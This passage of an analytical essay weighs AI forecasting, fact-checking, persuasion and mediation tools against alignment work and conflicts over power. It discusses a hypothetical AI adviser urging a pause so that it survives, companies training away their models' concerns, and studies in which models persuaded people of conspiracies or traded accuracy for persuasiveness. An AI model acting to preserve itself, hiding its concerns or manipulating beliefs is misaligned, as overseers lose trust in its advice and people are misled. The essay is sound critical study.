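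Other results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions and found no significant gain from newer or higher-tier versions of Claude. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 scored highest on factuality (0.76) but lowest on honesty (0.14), where the older GPT-4o scored 0.43. Across all the models, however, the two scores had a slight positive correlation. According to *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, models of similar capability differ in how well they judge and use their own confidence, which may mean that developers can train this skill separately from general capability.

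This evidence shows which abilities have arrived together under present training methods. A project aimed at one ability might still advance the others. If Byrnes is right that today's models lack the decisive skill, an index built from today's benchmarks may not measure it. Test format also distorts comparisons. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

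Still, the figures make a general ratio of one to one hard to believe. Teaching a model to widen its range when growth may stop, or to admit that it doesn't know, probably brings dangerous AI very little closer. But Byrnes's ratio could well be about right for a new training method that made models reason soundly about everything.

### Alignment first

Some skeptics think people working on AI for epistemics should do alignment research instead. Building on the market argument, they say companies will pay for good forecasters but have less reason to pay for control over systems that don't exist yet. They add that a failure to align a superintelligent system may be permanent, while a bad fact-checker can be replaced. If few people can do alignment research, they argue, those people shouldn't spend their time on software that someone else will sell.

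This argument is persuasive for a researcher who could do either job. It is much less persuasive for someone whose talent is getting a ministry to adopt new software, and 80,000 Hours asks for only a few hundred people. The argument also assumes that tools do little to reduce the main danger. Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors, and would more than halve the estimated probability of a takeover if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent. Calibrated beliefs would then remove at least 5 percentage points. If the benefit is proportional, tools that took people a fiftieth of the way to calibrated beliefs would remove about 0.1 points. Nobody has a comparable figure for moving the same people into alignment research, so neither side can show that its plan for them is better.

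Another objection is that people can't trust AI advice on questions where they can't check it. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the danger that powerful tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, even if the tools aren't seeking power. Its examples include people handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating conscious ones. Using other AI systems as judges may only shift the problem to the judges, because their errors can pass into the systems they approve and grow.

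In discussing slop, Demski describes a developer who tried an AI tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt. The developer at first thought it was like magic, but lost most of that enthusiasm within hours after deciding that the tool was tuned to the simple examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to have faults that take months or years to show. A minister who asks whether a treaty will hold for twenty years could rely on a bad answer for most of that time.

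The usual reply is that research on checking AI answers serves both aims. Finnveden points to three overlapping kinds of this research. In scalable oversight, researchers look for ways to supervise work that is too hard for people to judge as a whole, for instance by breaking an argument into steps and spot-checking some of them. In work on weak-to-strong generalization, they train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and study when it learns to do better than the supervisor. In work on eliciting latent knowledge, they try to get a model to report what it actually knows. These methods should help people understand things more than they help people build things, because builders can already test most of their results. They would also let people be more skeptical of an AI system's unsupported claims while still believing those it can back up.

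I find this reply convincing, though it justifies only part of the program. It gives funders a good reason to pay for experiments that test which arguments lead people to the truth, but no new reason to pay for a better Socratic coach. Until the methods work, AI advice is safest where someone can check it or will soon learn the outcome.

Commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Wei Dai observed that current models need far more data than people do, which holds them back in fields where data is scarce. If good epistemics in those fields requires models that learn as efficiently as people, achieving it means making AI far more capable in general. Dai worried that this work could succeed before alignment is ready, and asked how anyone could prevent that.

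How much closer better reasoning brings dangerous AI depends on the method used to improve it. Making models learn from much less data would probably bring dangerous AI much closer. Paying experts to record good judgments on hard questions would have a smaller effect, as would having several existing models debate under rules that people can inspect. Someone who shares Dai's worry can support these last two methods without supporting work on data efficiency.

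Good advice might also give people more time to solve alignment. In a passage quoted in the *Offramp* post, Dai suggests that strategically competent AI systems might realize that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and might convince people to pause. Dai offers this as a goal for people who are fairly confident that near-human AI is aligned but fear what comes after it. The demand for "alignment first" therefore applies to the adviser, which has to be trustworthy, but nobody needs to know yet how to align a superintelligence.

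David Mannheim, also quoted there, gives another reason to expect such advice: a model that helps build its successor is arranging its own replacement. I find this reason less comforting, because an adviser that recommends a pause in order to survive isn't aligned, and developers would have good grounds to ignore it.

They might ignore a sound adviser too. The *Offramp* post warns that groups relying on different models may get different advice, so that the cautious ones hold back while others race ahead. It also warns that AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Independent evaluators could look for such tampering with a test Finnveden proposes. They would ask an AI system pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches its developer's commercial interests, and publish any difference in how evasive it is or which sources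 it relies on.

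## Whether better reasoning settles conflicts over values and power

An honest, accurate AI adviser that no one has tampered with can still fail to prevent a harmful choice if the person it advises gains from that choice. How much this matters depends on whether catastrophes come mostly from mistakes or from people pursuing their own interests.

### Errors that nobody wants

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden guesses that accurate beliefs would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover. This assumes that hardly any powerful people want a takeover and that many of them underestimate the danger. Finnveden also attributes most of the risk of human extinction to such "unforced errors", and suspects that the people who don't want extinction could stop the few who do.

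One commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *Problems I've tried to legibilize* had given up on making decision-makers understand things that it isn't profitable for them to understand. The commenter said that many leaders, investors and early employees of AI companies started out very concerned about safety, yet the companies are now racing. If a worried leader slowed down, the commenter argued, investors would press them to speed up again, or rivals would overtake the company. Another participant replied that the heads of these companies don't want to lose control of AI, since they would suffer too, and would accept a solution if someone handed it to them.

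Both can be right, because a company gives up little by adopting a ready-made solution but loses its lead by slowing down. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10 percent while ten companies race, and each company that drops out lowers it by half a point. A chief executive who knows both figures exactly may still stay in, if keeping the company matters more to them than lowering the risk by half a point. When all ten reason this way, the risk stays at 10 percent, though together they could have cut it to 5. Finnveden's halving is still possible, since voters and governments with accurate beliefs could impose one rule on all ten, but they would have to agree on the rule.

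Scott Alexander gave the two outlooks their usual names in 2018. As *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* puts it, mistake theorists treat politics as a problem to solve and conflict theorists treat it as a war to win. Dai is unsure which outlook is right and thinks the truth may be a mix. The answer depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they have right answers. If everyone would eventually arrive at the same values, today's conflicts are mistakes. Dai doesn't expect anyone to settle soon whether they would.

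Dai draws a hopeful conclusion from this uncertainty. People who don't know what they should value also don't know how selfish they should be, so they shouldn't put everyone else at risk by grabbing power. An AI adviser that was good at philosophy might persuade its user of this in time. The argument is clever, but it relies on the skill that Dai thinks AI is worst at, and an ambitious user can switch to a more agreeable adviser.

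### Values that may not converge

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would agree on a single set of beliefs, values or plans if they had ample time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They drop the convergence axiom partly because some disagreements seem to persist however much education, information and time people have.

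Fairness is one of their examples. Some cultures divide things equally, some by need, some by effort and some by rank. Two villagers could agree on every fact about a harvest and still disagree about how to divide it. A forecast could show them how each rule would affect next year's harvest, which might change a few minds, but it couldn't show them which rule was fair.

The paper goes too far on questions of fact. It argues that standards of evidence vary between cultures just as manners do, so nobody should assume that views will converge on any kind of question. But an election forecast gets the same score whatever the forecaster's standards of evidence. Leibo and colleagues themselves distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible worldviews.

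Critics also object that few people in AI alignment believe in convergence, since most think an intelligent agent can have any values. The reply is that people absorb their values from their society and can't easily tell which of their rules outsiders share. A developer who tries to build only "common human values" into a Socratic coach may therefore build in local ones. This is a good reason to let communities adjust such tools, as Leibo and colleagues recommend.

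Their most useful point against Finnveden is that nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction, but people can still disagree about how much to spend on it and who should pay. Some groups won't act until others do, and once an effort is under way, each participant can save money by leaving the work to the rest. Better forecasts could show how large the danger is without settling either disagreement.

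### Experiments on changing minds

Finnveden hopes that AI will be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and cites an early test, "web of lies", in which it was. Later trials are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version performed similarly. Truth had an advantage only when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, which made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

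In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better prompts increased it by up to 27 percent. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasion they also reduced accuracy. A campaign that cares only about winning would probably accept the loss of accuracy.

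People do respond to arguments about candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with chatbots that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Both shifts are small, but larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

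Factual corrections have a weaker record. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues divided 2,480 voters into four groups, which saw misleading statements by Marine Le Pen about refugees, the official figures, both or neither. The figures improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce support for Le Pen (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2020). In the United States, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues similarly found that fact-checks of Trump's 2016 claims about crime and jobs made even his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not change their opinion of him (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020).

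The makers of a fact-checker could answer that a single correction is a weak intervention. But in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues combined coordinated trials in several countries, in which voters learned about their politicians' performance, and found no overall effect on how people voted. The main evidence that information can change votes comes from Brazil, where the government audited randomly chosen towns. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with those whose audits came out afterward. Mayors lost votes when the reports exposed corruption before the election, especially in places with local radio. Voters there already disliked corruption, and the audits told them who was corrupt. But a correction about refugee numbers doesn't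 help someone who supports Le Pen for other reasons decide how to vote.

The best-known AI system for helping people find common ground is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain wrote their views on a political question. The system drafted a group statement, the members criticized it, and the system revised it. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

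This is real movement, but the participants signed a statement without having to give up land, money or power. An earlier experiment suggests that conversation can improve without changing people's positions. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, had an AI assistant suggest more considerate wording to people arguing about gun control. The conversations improved, but participants' views on gun policy didn't shift.

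Deliberations run by AI may have trouble recruiting participants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by people. Citizens who stay away because they distrust AI may be the ones whose agreement a mediator most needs.

### When both sides know the odds

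The standard theory of war shows more exactly what information can fix. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational states would ever fight, since war is costly and they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. If state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the shares *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of whatever they are disputing, both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

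Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and a war over it would cost each side 10. If each side thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each values war at 75 − 10 = 65 and won't accept less. The two demands add up to 130, so no split satisfies both. If both sides come to accept that their chances are 50 percent, each values war at 40, and any split that gives each side 40 to 60 will do. More generally, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120 percent. An imperfect shared forecaster could therefore prevent this war by bringing the sides' combined overconfidence below the combined cost of fighting.

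Forecasters would help most where nationalism or the complexity of war has misled the generals. Secrets are harder to deal with, because each state knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. It often can't prove its strength, because explaining how it would win might let the enemy prepare. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspection, which would check compliance without revealing confidential information. If both governments trusted it, such an AI inspector could see the secret plans and report only an agreed conclusion.

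Accurate beliefs are not enough to prevent war when power is about to shift. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, each would lose 10 by fighting, and only the later split counts. Both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 50 to 90 percent. B gets 50 − 10 = 40 by fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, which leaves B at most 20. So B fights now, even though both sides' beliefs are accurate. A promise by A to be generous later would satisfy both sides, but B has no reason to believe it. An accurate forecast could even cause the war, because B would have waited if it had wrongly expected the odds to stay at 50 percent.

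Concessions today may not solve the problem. In Fearon's fuller model the states divide a new prize in every period, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before. B attacks if

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift. With chances of 50 and 90 percent, δ at 0.9 and a war that costs B a tenth of one year's prize, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.001. Attacking is worth 4.9 years of the prize to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.81, even if A hands over everything in the first year. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of power also lie behind the other commitment problems that Fearon describes.

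Powerful AI could cause such a shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers rivals who fear that the United States will use such AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think the US would struggle to make a believable promise of restraint if its dominance were certain. Penalties that seem large today might look trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims could change. But real rivals don't know whether such dominance is possible or how the US would use it, so moderate reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

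The earlier example shows how much reassurance B would need. Suppose A and B agree to keep their military chances equal and to split the prize evenly. B gets 50 if the agreement holds, at most 20 if it fails, and 40 from fighting now. Waiting is better for B if it thinks the agreement has more than a two-thirds chance of holding. An inspection system that raised B's confidence from 60 to 70 percent would therefore prevent the war.

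In these conflicts, tools for verifying agreements have a clearer use than tools for predicting events. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that countries could be cautious with more confidence if they knew that rivals weren't cutting corners. But building a verification system is itself a political task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists substantial political will among the requirements and assumes that well-funded states will try hard to get around the checks.

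Detecting a violation also doesn't reverse it. If a cheating state could gain a decisive lead in three months and inspectors needed four to notice, B would be right to ignore the inspectors' assurances. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements resting on verification alone could become unstable and dangerous. Controls built into AI chips could block some violations instead of just reporting them, but governments would still have to agree to install the controls.

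### Who gets the tools

Tools that prevent a war can still make one side stronger. If only A has a good forecaster, A may learn that B would accept as little as 41 of the 100 and offer that. Both sides avoid the war, but A gets 59, when equally informed negotiators might have settled on 50. 80,000 Hours warns that groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain illegitimate advantages over those without them, which in extreme cases could enable a power grab. For instance, someone planning a coup could use forecasting tools to predict which generals are likely to stay loyal.

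Coordination tools carry a similar risk. In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts that a world where everyone coordinates is much better than one where nobody does, but denies that every step toward it is an improvement. If three large sellers learn to coordinate and their customers don't, the customers pay more. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes trusted AI intermediaries with which groups could share sensitive information without disclosing it more widely. Rival states could use one to reach an arms agreement, but military officers could also use one to find out safely how many of them would join a coup.

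80,000 Hours would respond by making the tools widely available. Finnveden goes further and thinks that, if the tools are powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Checking is often easier than planning, since it may take less skill to see that a bill concentrates power than to draft one that does so effectively. But this advantage disappears if the planning is secret. Wide access to software also doesn't give an opposition party a government's computing power or military force.

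*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (Hadshar, 2026) gives the fullest reply. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote it in half an hour and says in a footnote that she is giving only the favorable case and expects others to give the unfavorable one. She argues that control of information has played a significant part in coups and in the decline of democracies, so tools that improve public understanding should matter too. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, she says, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority. Courts and legislatures could also resist more easily, because they respond to public opinion.

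Hadshar acknowledges gaps in this defense. A strong enough executive can act first and ignore its unpopularity, or make a deal with powerful private interests against the public. She responds to the first case by asking why people wouldn't have seen it coming and organized to prevent it. One possible answer, based on Fearon's model, is that they did see it coming but couldn't make binding commitments to one another.

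The argument also assumes that most people see a concentration of power as against their interests. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of their other political preferences. Many voters might still vote for their party after learning from a perfect fact-checker that it was weakening the courts.

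Hadshar is more convincing when she argues that the tools can help without mass adoption. Journalists could search public records automatically to expose a plot, and lawyers or economists could trace the origins of a misleading claim before advising a legislature. Neither group needs a new law or a change in most voters' values. She notes that forecasting and scenario planning for influential elites carry dual-use risks, since they might be seeking power themselves. A tool for tracing public claims is safer to spread, because it helps investigators, who can publish the evidence they find, much more than it helps conspirators.
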